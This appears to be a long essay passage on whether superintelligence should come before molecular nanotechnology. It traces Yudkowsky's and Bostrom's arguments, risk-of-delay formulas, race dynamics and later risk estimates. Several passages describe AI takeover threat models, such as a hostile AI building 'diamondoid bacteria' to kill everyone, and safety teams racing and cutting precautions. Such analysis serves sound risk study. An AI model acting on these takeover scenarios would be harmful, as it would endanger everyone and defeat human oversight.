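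If a few thousand people were living out of reach on space stations, humanity might recover even from a nanowar that killed everyone on earth. The stations would offer much less protection from a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people into space. The stations would therefore reduce the extinction risk from nanotechnology but leave the risk from AI about the same, which weakens the case for hurrying AI.

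### Speeding up one technology or slowing down another

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, from his 2002 paper on existential risks, is more general than Yudkowsky's race. He thought bans on profitable technologies would probably fail, so people should instead try to influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what sequence. In biotechnology, for example, he thought they should speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors and delay biological weapons. He wrote that an advance that helps attackers and defenders equally makes no difference to security unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead over its potential enemies.

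He added that how much "we" can affect depends on who "we" are. A government can fund one field and cut funding for another, but a philosopher or a small nonprofit can mostly just publish arguments, and people who want the opposite order may read them too. If everyone tries to speed up the technology they consider protective, many technologies will speed up, and the order may not change much.

Yudkowsky (2006) divided strategies by how many people must cooperate. A local strategy needs only a group with enough talent and money for a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most voters, legislators or countries. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses. He wrote, "Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy", while slowing down a dangerous one is "a difficult majoritarian strategy". Halting a technology usually requires a unanimous strategy, which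 he called impossible. He thought it much easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change.

This explains why people who wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology talked about speeding up AI and hardly ever about delaying nanotechnology, although either would change the order. But if a small group can speed up a technology it considers good, another small group, such as Zyvex, can speed up one that turns out to be bad.

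Bostrom and Yudkowsky both wanted to favour protective technologies, but they also disagreed about whether computing was one of them. In 2002 Bostrom saw a strong initial case for vigorously pursuing information technology, along with surveillance and ways of making people more intelligent. He argued that information technology would make people collectively smarter and help them enforce regulations. In 2006 Yudkowsky counted anything that increases computing power as a net negative, because of the danger of AI built by brute force. People who agree to favour protective technologies may therefore still disagree about which ones to speed up.

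By 2006 Yudkowsky had also become more careful about how far anyone could change the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended asking which technologies people would like to see first only "within the realistic bounds" of their power to speed them up or slow them down. Discussing efforts to make humans more intelligent, he wrote that if one technology is naturally much easier than another, people may be unable to make the harder one arrive first. In 2000 he had proposed doing this, with AI ten years behind nanotechnology. He still strongly preferred to have Friendly AI before nanotechnology, but he now added "all else being equal".

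### Whether nanotechnology needs AI

The timetable treats AI and nanotechnology as independent developments. Some Extropians disagreed. Clemmensen (1999) wrote in *Re: Nanotech Arms Race* that "nanotech without SI [superintelligence] is essentially impossible", a view he had set out in an essay three years earlier. He was replying to another member, Billy Brown, who doubted that anyone could own a machine that built whatever it was told to. Brown argued that its makers would first need a fully sentient AI and would then have to cripple its goals, and that somebody would set one free within a week. Clemmensen agreed, and asked why anyone who accepted this would go on discussing attack and defence.

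His own example makes the claim less absolute than it sounds. It involved machines working in the Oort cloud, the distant shell of comets around the sun. They would find comets, separate the metals from the carbon, calculate trajectories, and build shells, fusion reactors and mass drivers (electromagnetic launchers). He chose this example because he thought a human could write a non-sentient program to do it all. If such a program could run mines and factories in deep space, a similar one could probably run a weapons factory on earth without superintelligence.

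Fabulich (2000) argued more fully, in *No nanotech before AI*, that assemblers would be of limited use until machines could control long, complicated jobs. People already had cranes, robot arms and every other tool needed to put up a building, but nobody could give robots a pile of steel and concrete and have them build a skyscraper from the blueprints. Nor could robots build other robots by themselves. An assembler would be another kind of tool, so when the first one worked, nanotechnology would be about where ordinary robotics was in 2000. Drexler had described assemblers growing a rocket engine from raw materials. Fabulich expected progress towards that to be unstoppable but gradual, and thought that people working without AI might not get there within the century.

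Fabulich considered AI the technology that makes nanotechnology possible, because a superintelligent AI could solve the control problem. Uploading would in turn need nanotechnology to take a brain apart and record it. The three technologies would therefore have to arrive in that order, and no one could beat AI in a race because, as he put it, "you have to use AI to cross the finish line".

The comparison with skyscrapers works best for complicated products. A lump of diamond is the same pattern repeated, and a replicator needs instructions for only one object, itself. Bacteria copy themselves without any intelligence. So the argument is a good reason to doubt that the first assembler would quickly lead to spaceships and medical machines, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could lead to something crude and deadly.

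Yudkowsky replied the next day and conceded that nanotechnology might not be fully automated at first. Anything more complicated than raw diamond might need a team of engineers to assemble it painstakingly and watch for errors. Materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too much for anything except nanocomputers, and the price might fall tenfold every year or so. At that rate it would take six to nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram. In 1999 he had expected the whole change to take about a year.

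He still thought nanotechnology was dangerous. Automated production of plain diamond would be enough to give one side superior fighter jets, he wrote, and cheap isotope separation, followed by mass-produced nuclear weapons, would come not long afterwards. But these dangers differ from the replicators in his earlier messages, and he expected humanity to survive a nuclear war. A slow start to nanotechnology would still threaten millions or billions of people, but it would be less likely to kill everyone before an AI could help.

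If Fabulich was right, the argument for hurrying fails, because superintelligence will come first anyway. But the order is fixed only if nanotechnology requires a full superintelligence. If good design software or a moderately capable AI is enough, nanotechnology could arrive before superintelligence, and work that speeds up AI would bring both closer.

### What happened to the forecasts

No one has built an assembler. Drexler's date of 2015 has passed, and so has 2020, the end of the range in which Yudkowsky was 95% confident. As of October 2026, the midpoint he had settled on was about 16 years in the past. The Singularity Institute produced no seed AI either. AI is nonetheless ahead of nanotechnology, since AI systems now outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, though none is a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The most likely causes are faster chips, enormous quantities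 of data and commercial investment. People had reasons to build AI other than protecting the world from assemblers.

Chemists and physicists can place atoms precisely, but only slowly and on a small scale. In 2000 Yudkowsky could already cite the letters "IBM", which researchers had spelled out in xenon atoms, and experiments that had made chemical bonds by mechanical force. Today laboratories can use the tip of a scanning probe microscope to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and add other atoms in the gaps. Zyvex Labs, a successor to the firm that Yudkowsky expected to build the assembler, develops tools for this kind of work. These techniques can make tiny patterns on a surface, but they cannot build another microscope.

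The investments that made Yudkowsky move his date forward may have misled him. The United States announced its National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, but the public money went mostly to materials, electronics and medicine, and very little went to assemblers. This probably slowed molecular nanotechnology a good deal, without the global campaign that Yudkowsky thought slowing a technology would require. Many scientists also thought assemblers could not work, which may have contributed. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, argued that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to handle single atoms and would stick to whatever they picked up. Drexler answered that his designs did not need such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes already position molecules for reactions. The exchange ended in 2003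 without agreement.

More has happened with proteins, which Drexler proposed in the 1980s as the material for the first molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AI program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory experiments. By 2025 researchers were using AI to design working enzymes unlike any found in nature. These proteins are soft, mostly work in water, and are a long way from a machine that builds with diamond. But AI has contributed more to this first step than anything else, which fits Fabulich's order better than Yudkowsky's.

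In 2006 Yudkowsky imagined that an AI able to work out how proteins fold could order its first molecular machines from commercial laboratories, and that this would take about a week. If the AI thought a million times faster than a person, a week would give it some 19,000 years of thinking. AlphaFold has since solved a large part of the folding problem, and no nanotechnology followed within five years. This shows that folding was only one of several obstacles, but it does not refute Yudkowsky, since AlphaFold is a narrow program that cannot plan.

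In 2022 he gave the scenario its best-known form, in which a hostile AI builds "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines made of diamond-like material that run on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at once. Critics replied that hardly anyone has done experiments on building with diamond in this way, and that the phrase makes a speculative idea sound established. They also doubt that thinking can replace experiments. Even very capable AI systems, they argue, would have to build laboratories, run huge numbers of tests and deal with the shortcomings that every new technology has, all of which takes time.

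Defenders answer that somebody in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss aeroplanes and thinking machines, because the natural philosophers of the time had no idea how to build them. Human research abilities have since grown enormously, and AI could make them grow again. If each tenfold increase in research effort has a 5% chance of success when the earlier ones have failed, a thousandfold increase has about a 14% chance and a ten-billionfold increase about a 40% chance. The 5% is a guess, and the two sides would also disagree about how many tenfold increases a planet's worth of AI could supply in a year.

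Critics and defenders of molecular nanotechnology tend to agree that people working without advanced AI will not build assemblers any time soon. This agreement matters more to the order of the two technologies than their disagreements do. But the race Yudkowsky described required a human laboratory to build an assembler while AI was still years away.

### What a missing deadline does to the case for haste

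Delaying superintelligence does much less harm if nanotechnology is not expected soon. In the previous section's worked example, superintelligence carried a 30% risk and nanotechnology a 20% risk, and developing superintelligence first raised the chance of survival by 14 percentage points. Waiting a year lowers the chance of survival by those 14 points multiplied by the chance that nanotechnology arrives during that year. Yudkowsky's curve gave a 65% chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2007 and 2015, or about 8% a year. A year's delay in that period would lower the chance of survival by about 1.1 percentage points.

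| View of nanotechnology | Cost of a year's delay at 8% a year | Cost of a year's delay at 0.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk | 1.1 points | 0.07 points |
| Certain catastrophe, as Yudkowsky believed in 2001 | 5.7 points | 0.35 points |

The figure of 0.5% a year is arbitrary, and someone who believes in assemblers might choose a higher one, but the conclusion depends strongly on the date. Someone who accepts every other premise, including that nanotechnology would certainly be fatal, loses only about a third of a percentage point in the chance of survival by waiting a year. Any precaution that takes a year and lowers the risk from superintelligence by more than that is worth taking.

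If nanotechnology needs advanced AI, even this small disadvantage of delaying AI disappears, because the delay would hold back nanotechnology by about as much. Speeding up AI would then bring the weapons sooner. The important interval would be the one between the first AI able to design an assembler and the first superintelligence able to protect people from one. Speeding up the whole field shortens that interval only by leaving less time to prepare for both.

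Yudkowsky's original case depended on the deadline more than Bostrom's did. In 1999 he wrote that, from an altruistic point of view, he did not care whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a rush because he expected humanity to destroy itself first, mainly through nanotechnology. Bostrom also wanted a superintelligence to protect people from other existential risks, so he would still have some reason to want one early in a world without assemblers. That reason is stronger the more dangerous the remaining risks are each year.

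## Whether superintelligence becomes safer if it comes later

People who wanted superintelligence before nanotechnology usually assumed that superintelligence would be equally dangerous whenever it was built. If the danger instead falls over time, hurrying is justified only if the benefit of getting superintelligence before nanotechnology outweighs the added danger. Yudkowsky stopped favoring haste in late 2002, after rethinking his early AI designs. In 2014, Bostrom examined the assumption that the danger stays constant and concluded that it was probably false.

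### How Yudkowsky gave up haste

Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 treated almost any Singularity as acceptable and hardly allowed for a bad superintelligence. He wrote that people had to create an AI to win and outrace nanotechnology to avoid losing. By the plan's definition of failure, an AI that killed everyone and carried on alone would not be a loss, because the solar system would still contain intelligent life. But he added that widespread war and billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure".

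Eight years later, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that he had grown up thinking the future was indestructible. He gave up part of that belief when he accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but he still thought that if people survived, the Singularity would happen and would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". In the formula for the two orders, this means that S, the risk from superintelligence, is zero. Waiting then has no benefit, and any risk from nanotechnology is enough to justify hurrying.

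By 2001 he no longer thought that a superintelligence would automatically be benevolent. *Creating Friendly AI* explained how designers might build benevolence in, partly by having the machine treat its goals as approximations that its programmers could have got wrong. But he saw this as extra work for the project and did not slow down. He later wrote that he had noticed the problem without emotionally believing he could fail at it, like a teenager who knows about car accidents and doesn't fasten the seat belt.

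He changed his mind in late 2002, when he revisited AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and worked out what they would have done, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that they would have killed everyone, and decided that he had to stop and say he did not yet know how to build a safe AI.

His explanation of why this took him so long has little to do with nanotechnology. He thought he might have been reluctant to lose momentum towards the Singularity, but that mostly he had not wanted to admit he wasn't ready to write code, an admission that greatly lowers a researcher's standing in the field. People tidy up their past motives when they recall them, but his account suggests that the nanotechnology deadline was only one reason for the hurry.

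Yudkowsky also came to reject an argument he used to make, that a project which delays for safety will lose to projects that don't care about it. He had realised that he was "not being graded on a curve", so even the best project could kill everyone. This does not fully answer the argument. Suppose a careful project has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 90% chance. If one of them is certain to build a superintelligence this year, humanity is better off with the careful one. His point matters if there is another option, such as getting both projects to wait or using the time to bring the 60% down.

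Other people's projects continued after he stopped his own. In a December 2002 message, which a reader quoted under the 2008 essay, he said he would gladly see research organisations work on raising human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year to spend. But he wrote that too few people were interested to support such projects, and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He wanted more time to work on safety, but expected faster computers to reduce the time available.

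Yudkowsky's later view is bleaker. According to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, they conclude that a superintelligence built with methods like today's will have both the reason and the ability to kill everybody, and so will do it. Anyone who agrees with them has no reason to want such a superintelligence before nanotechnology, because it would kill the people it was supposed to protect.

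### Order and timing in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom returned to the question in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, where he treats the order in which the technologies arrive separately from when they arrive. He lists many more dangers that a superintelligence could remove than he did in 2003. It could deal with asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, and it would reduce accidents by making fewer mistakes than people do. If it became a singleton, the single authority described earlier, it would also end wars and technology races. He lists nanotechnology alongside other hazards such as synthetic biology, climate engineering and tools for social control.

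Bostrom argued that if the risks from nature and existing hazards are small, it matters that superintelligence arrives before the other dangerous technologies, but the date itself "may not be so important". He added in a note that developing superintelligence earlier reduces the risks from those technologies only if it then arrives before one that would otherwise have come first. Bringing it forward from 2050 to 2040 would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology if the first assembler would have been built in 2060 anyway.

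He then conceded that all such arguments assume superintelligence is equally risky whenever it is created. He saw "several quite strong reasons" to expect the risk to fall considerably over several decades. One concerns the control problem, which is how to make sure a superintelligence does what its makers intended. People had only recently recognised the problem, most of the best ideas about it were at most about a decade old, and Bostrom thought useful progress might continue for a century or more. He called this a very strong consideration against creating superintelligence extremely early.

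The other reason is that the world in general might improve. Violence might decline, countries might cooperate more, and people might get better education and more practice in thinking about global risks. Bostrom presented this as an optimist's hope and said its weight depends on how optimistic one is. Anyone who thinks international cooperation has worsened since 2014 has reason to think that superintelligence would be less safe if it came later.

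He thought the case for delay was especially plausible if superintelligence is much more dangerous than the other new technologies. In 2003 he had recommended building it "as soon as possible", with great care. By 2014 he still argued for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but no longer argued for speed in general.

He also qualified his view of which technology should come first. In a note, he suggested that humanity might do better to face an easier challenge before superintelligence, because handling nanotechnology could force countries to build better institutions and learn to plan together. He did not endorse this idea, and he declined to work out the full comparison, which would have to include the faster computers that assemblers would make, cheap manufacturing and better surveillance. The idea also requires that humanity survive the first challenge and learn from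 it. Nuclear weapons led to some useful treaties and hotlines, but the states that had them went on building up their arsenals for decades.

### Risks that grow with time and risks that people take once

Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks to decide how fast technology in general should develop. A state risk comes from being in some condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, a soldier is more likely to be shot the longer he keeps his head above the parapet. A step risk comes from making a transition and ends when the transition is over. For example, running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger.

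Asteroids, supervolcanoes and the chance of a great war between rival states are state risks. Bostrom thought that creating a superintelligence might be a step risk if it happened quickly. The danger would then depend on how well the machine's makers had prepared, and might hardly depend on whether it took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours to surpass them.

State risks are a reason to hurry through dangerous conditions, while step risks are a reason to prepare. Bostrom judged that the state risk in 2014 was low. He thought an existential catastrophe would be very unlikely if technology stayed as it was for a decade, while ten more years of preparation might make later steps much safer. Humanity's long survival is consistent with this judgment, at least for natural hazards. If they had carried even a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of humans lasting 200,000 years would have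 been about two in a billion.

Developing nanotechnology is also a step risk, but during a delay it behaves much like a state risk, because nobody knows when somebody will succeed. Each year without a superintelligence brings some chance that the first assembler arrives before there is anything to protect people from it. The yearly risk is the chance of arrival that year multiplied by the chance that arrival ends in catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe on arrival is 20%, the yearly risk is 1.6% at the 8% arrival rate of Yudkowsky's old timetable, and 0.1% at an arrival rate of 0.5%.

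*Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's objection to Bostrom's low estimate. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have seen no sign that any civilisation has spread across space. Some step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation must therefore stop almost everything, and writers call this step the Great Filter. If it is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway superintelligence, because a machine that spread across the stars would be as visible as a civilisation that did. The danger would then come from something else, perhaps something nobody has thought of, and a long wait for superintelligence would be much riskier than Bostrom supposed.

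Readers of the discussion guide answered that an AI could destroy its makers without then spreading into space, so astronomers would see nothing in that case either. One reader also thought the known dangers were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as evidence that the hard step is behind us, perhaps at the origin of life. The absence of visible alien civilisations is therefore a reason to be less sure that the yearly risk is low, but we can't calculate the risk from it.

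### How long a delay is worth

Bostrom gave no formula for the trade-off, but a simple one will do. Let h be the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything except superintelligence, and S(T) the risk from a superintelligence that people build after waiting T years. Assume that a safe superintelligence removes all the other risks. The chance of survival is then

P(T) = e^(−hT) × (1 − S(T))

The chance of a good outcome is the chance of getting through the wait multiplied by the chance that the superintelligence is safe when it comes. Suppose that S, the chance that it is unsafe, is 0.30 now and falls by one percentage point a year. Waiting one year raises the chance that it is safe from 0.70 to 0.71, a relative gain of about 1.4%. The wait therefore raises the chance of a good outcome only if h, the chance of a catastrophe during that year, is below about 1.4%.

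| Yearly risk h | No delay | 10 years' delay | 20 years' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 1.6% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 3% | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

An annual risk of 1.4% compounds to about a 75% chance of catastrophe over a century, while 0.1% compounds to about 10%. Someone who rejects a delay because h is above 1.4% must believe that a world without superintelligence would probably destroy itself within a hundred years, as Yudkowsky believed in 2000.

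A short delay is worthwhile if h is less than the yearly fall in S divided by (1 − S), so the threshold depends on how dangerous superintelligence is now. For a pessimist who puts S at 0.95 and expects it to fall by one percentage point a year, waiting is worthwhile at any h below 20%. For an optimist who puts S at 0.05 and expects it to fall by a tenth of a percentage point a year, waiting is worthwhile only if h is below roughly 0.1%. These figures illustrate Bostrom's remark about very dangerous superintelligence.

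A steady fall of one point a year is optimistic over long periods, since it would make superintelligence perfectly safe after thirty years. More plausibly, the easy gains come first. Suppose S starts falling at the same rate but levels off towards 0.10, closing about 5% of the remaining gap each year. The best delay is then 49 years if h is 0.1%, 18 years if h is 0.5% and 6 years if h is 1%. In the last case, the delay raises the chance of survival only from 0.70 to 0.71, a gain smaller than the error in any of the inputs.

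A constant h is also wrong for nanotechnology, which can arrive for the first time only once. Suppose it has an 8% chance of arriving each year and a 20% risk on arrival, there are no other dangers, and S falls steadily. Waiting lowers the chance of survival by about a tenth of a percentage point over the first few years, as the threshold implies. But the total risk from nanotechnology can never exceed 20%, while superintelligence keeps getting safer. The chance of survival is 0.70 with no delay, 0.71 with a ten-year delay and 0.76 with a twenty-year delay. So even on something like Yudkowsky's timetable, a long delay could have been worthwhile, provided that nanotechnology was survivable and did not make AI more dangerous.

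He later thought that nanotechnology would make AI more dangerous by providing cheap nanocomputers. If S is ten points higher whenever nanotechnology has come first, the ten-year delay gives 0.67 and the twenty-year delay 0.69, both worse than no delay. So this extra danger can be enough by itself to make delaying superintelligence the worse choice.

### Whether safety can be learned in advance

The formula does not imply that S, the risk from superintelligence, falls simply because superintelligence comes later. Reducing S requires safety work, and people disagree about whether that work can be done before capable AI exists.

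Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, commented on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* to object to what he took to be Yudkowsky's plan, which was to solve friendliness completely before building a powerful AI. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss something important. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a less careful group would build one first. Another commenter replied that overtaking rivals is useful only to someone who can offer a better outcome, and that without friendliness, building AI sooner only brings disaster sooner. A third commenter hoped that whoever solved friendliness could combine the solution with someone else's nearly finished AI.

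Bostrom leaned towards the view that theory could come first. He contrasted the control problem with one that people solve by experience. If everyone knew that a future weapon would give each later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe, humanity would want as many years as possible beforehand to get out of the habit of war. He thought the control problem calls mainly for foresight and insight, and nobody can gain direct experience of a superintelligence until it is too late. On this view, success depends on how much good thinking people have done by then, and the number of years may not matter in itself.

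That led him to favour making people more intelligent, even though cleverer researchers would also build AI sooner. He expected greater intelligence to help work on control more than work on AI, because control depends more on exceptional ability and less on trial and error.

Later research has given Legg a good deal of support. Researchers now train language models on people's ratings of their answers, test the models for deception and examine what goes on inside them. Nobody could have done this in 2000, because it requires a working model. Ten extra years before capable AI might therefore have lowered S very little, while one extra year between capable AI and superintelligence might lower it a lot. On this view the early enthusiasts lost little by hurrying, provided that developers slow down later. Bostrom's worry remains that methods that work on a system weaker than its makers may fail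 on one that is far stronger, and nobody can test them on such a system until it exists.

Another argument is that an early start gives people more time to prepare. Bostrom took it from Drexler, who had made it about nanotechnology. It assumes that society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way, and that an effort that starts early takes longer because the supporting technology is less advanced. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar outline from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, applies the same reasoning to superintelligence. Suppose that an effort begun in 2000 takes 30 years, while one begun in 2025 takes 15. The early start brings superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2040, but doubles the time in which people can see it coming. The extra time helps only if people use it. AI research had been going on for decades before most governments paid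 any attention to its dangers, which suggests that research alone does little to make people prepare.

A recent proposal relies on S falling. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a dire 2025 forecast of AI development, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its researchers accept that people cannot prevent superintelligence, but think that slowing down would give the world time to prepare. If S falls by one percentage point a year from 0.30, this delay of about 14 years lowers the total risk as long as h is below about 1.3%.

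### Races and spare hardware

S could also rise during a delay, in which case waiting would be a mistake even if h were zero. The most likely cause is competition. Bostrom described a simple model in which several teams race to build the first superintelligence, and each chooses how much to spend on safety. Spending on safety slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and its safety spending determines how dangerous the superintelligence is.

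If all the teams are equally capable, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins. Each team therefore has a reason to take slightly fewer than the others, and the only stable outcome is that no team takes any. The danger falls if the teams differ greatly in ability, because a clear leader can take some precautions and still win. The danger is greater with five teams than with two, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. It also grows as the teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is behind takes more risks. Giving teams a stake in one another's success reduces the danger.

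A delay therefore helps if teams use it to merge or agree on precautions, but does harm if it lets more teams catch up. A careful team that pauses alone may only increase the risk. In an earlier example, a careful team with a 10% risk of failure had an even chance of beating rivals with a 50% risk, which made S 0.30. If pausing cuts that team's chance of being first to 25%, S rises to 0.40.

Spare hardware has a similar effect. If people pause AI research while chip makers carry on, the hardware overhang grows, and the first superintelligence may arrive more suddenly and be less well understood. For a delay to be reasonably sure to lower S, it would have to include the leading rivals and probably restrict computing power as well. That would take broad agreement, which Yudkowsky expected to be out of reach.

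### Future generations and people alive now

The formula counts only the chance of survival, so it gives no weight to what people would miss if superintelligence came in fifty years instead of tomorrow. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) explains why someone who cares about all future lives equally can ignore that loss.

He first estimated how many potential lives are lost through delay. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. Using a figure from Robert Bradbury, the Extropian who thought nanotechnology would create the superintelligence, he assumed that a planet-sized computer at each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, that is enough to simulate about 10³⁸ lives per century. Even if only biological people count, with ten billion around each star, every second of delay loses over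 ten trillion potential lives.

Someone who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have every reason to hurry. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years loses less than 1% of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. By the same arithmetic a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one part in a billion. (The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *astronomical waste* notes that writers usually apply the phrase to the loss from extinction, although Bostrom coined it for the cost of delay.)

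This is consistent with the advice Bostrom gave in the same year to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He wanted it built quickly because he thought that would reduce the total risk. Once he doubted that, the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* favoured delay.

The conclusion changes on a person-affecting view, which holds that morality concerns people who exist or will exist anyway, and that it is no loss if possible people are never born. Delay is then very bad, because people alive now will die while they wait, and will miss the much longer lives that a superintelligence might make possible by stopping ageing. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that this view favours rushing ahead with many risky technologies.

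He illustrated it with a death rate of 1% a year and a 20% risk of extinction from superintelligence. A person picked at random then has an 80% chance of benefiting if it comes now. If it comes a year later, the person must also live through the year, so the risk has to fall by about 0.8 points just to break even. Adding the same death rate to the delay formula lowers the threshold for h from about 1.4% to 0.4%. With h at 0.1%, a ten-year delay raises a living person's chance of benefiting only from 0.70 to 0.72, where the chance of human survival rises to 0.79. (His work on timing in 2026, which the next section covers, starts from this kind of calculation.)

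Averages do not show the conflict between the old and the young. Most people have far less than a 1% chance of dying in the next year, because most deaths occur among the old and frail. Bostrom noticed that a majority might therefore vote every year to wait one more year for a safer superintelligence. It would then never arrive, though everybody would have preferred getting it eventually to never getting it.

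The person-affecting view may eventually stop favouring speed. *Superintelligence 27* points out that once there is even a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, people alive now have much more to lose from a catastrophe and less to gain by rushing. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom named molecular nanotechnology as one such means, because it might halt and reverse ageing. Somebody who wants superintelligence mainly to live longer therefore has some reason to prefer that nanotechnology come first.

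## How the argument figures in later views on how soon AI should arrive

By 2014 neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom still used the ordering argument as a reason to hurry, and hardly anyone since has set a deadline for AI by the expected date of the first assembler. Many people still want AI soon because it would protect humanity from some danger, but they didn't necessarily get the idea from the Extropians. Two people can easily both think that a powerful protector would be useful without one having read the other. Similar reasoning is therefore only a resemblance unless an author cites, quotes or restates the old argument, which counts as documented influence.

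Goertzel's view draws on the argument. He knew the early Singularity Institute circle, wrote about its hopes, and proposed an "AI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies, including nanotechnology. The 2025 Forethought paper, which focuses more on the dangers of pathogens and drones than on those of molecular assemblers, resembles the argument more than it draws on it.

### Other dangers in nanotechnology's place

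Nanotechnology gradually faded from the argument. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, still named it alongside biotechnology and machine intelligence as a likely source of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, then his colleague at Oxford, estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, but gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) interviewed Ord about the largest risks in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, and EA Crux Project's *Toby Ord* lists his figures for these risks alongside those for nuclear war and climate change.

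| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI with the wrong goals | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other known risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All risks, including some not shown | 1 in 6 |

The 1 in 50 figure covers several other dangers besides nanotechnology. In 1999, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of failing at 70% or more, mainly because of nanotechnology.

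Without AI, Ord's total comes to about a 7.4% chance of catastrophe within the century. Spread evenly, this gives a yearly risk from everything except superintelligence, h, of about 0.08%. For AI, Ord gave roughly even odds that people build AI more capable than humanity this century, and a one-in-five chance that they then lose control of their future. So S, the risk from superintelligence if somebody builds it, is about 20%. Under the delay rule in the previous section, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers S by more than h × (1 − S), or 0.06 of a percentage point. A year of safety work that cut the risk from 20% to 19.9% would therefore justify the delay.

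On these numbers, protection from other existential risks is a very weak reason to hurry. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers show only the right order of magnitude. But even if his estimates for every risk except AI were five times too low, the threshold would still be under 0.4 percentage points a year. His figures are also slightly low for this purpose, because they already allow for the chance that a safe superintelligence arrives during the century and removes some of the other dangers.

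Engineered pandemics are the closest substitute for nanowar in the argument, because the worst pathogens do not exist yet and superintelligence could still come before them. With S at 20% and the pandemic risk at 1 in 30, the chance of survival is 80% if superintelligence comes first and about 77% if the pathogens do. The advantage is under three percentage points, compared with 14 in the worked example for nanotechnology. Never building superintelligence would give a 97% chance of survival. Hurrying therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks there is at least an 86% chance that people will build superintelligence later anyway, and that it will be no safer then.

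Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, so superintelligence can no longer come before them. They add to the yearly risk, h, so the argument about order becomes one about when superintelligence should arrive. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI about four years after *The Precipice* came out. Even if the nuclear risk had risen tenfold in that time, it would add only about 0.01% a year to h.

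Replacing nanotechnology with pathogens and warheads also removes a premise of the argument. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would make AI more dangerous by supplying enormously powerful computers, and pathogens and warheads don't do that. Instead, AI may help people make pathogens, so the first dangerous replicators could be living ones that an AI helped to design. Anyone who argues for developing AI quickly then has to count the damage it does before it can protect people, a period that the enthusiasts of 2000 expected to be brief.

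### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom described the danger without tying it to any particular technology. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it, and nobody knows whether the urn contains one. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

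That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everybody opposes, no global authority can settle disputes between states, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always be willing to cause harm. Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". If physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear explosion at home from common materials, cities would probably not have lasted long, even though most people would never have wanted to destroy one.

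An assembler fits Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities well. Yudkowsky's lone worker who could build an arsenal in hours is a case of "easy nukes", and two governments tempted to strike first are an example of another type. Bostrom concluded that stabilising a vulnerable world would take far stronger preventive policing and global governance, and he did not present superintelligence as the way out. The earlier argument's influence is partly documented, since he restated his principle of differential technological development. He kept the 2002 diagnosis but did not repeat the recommendation to get superintelligence early.

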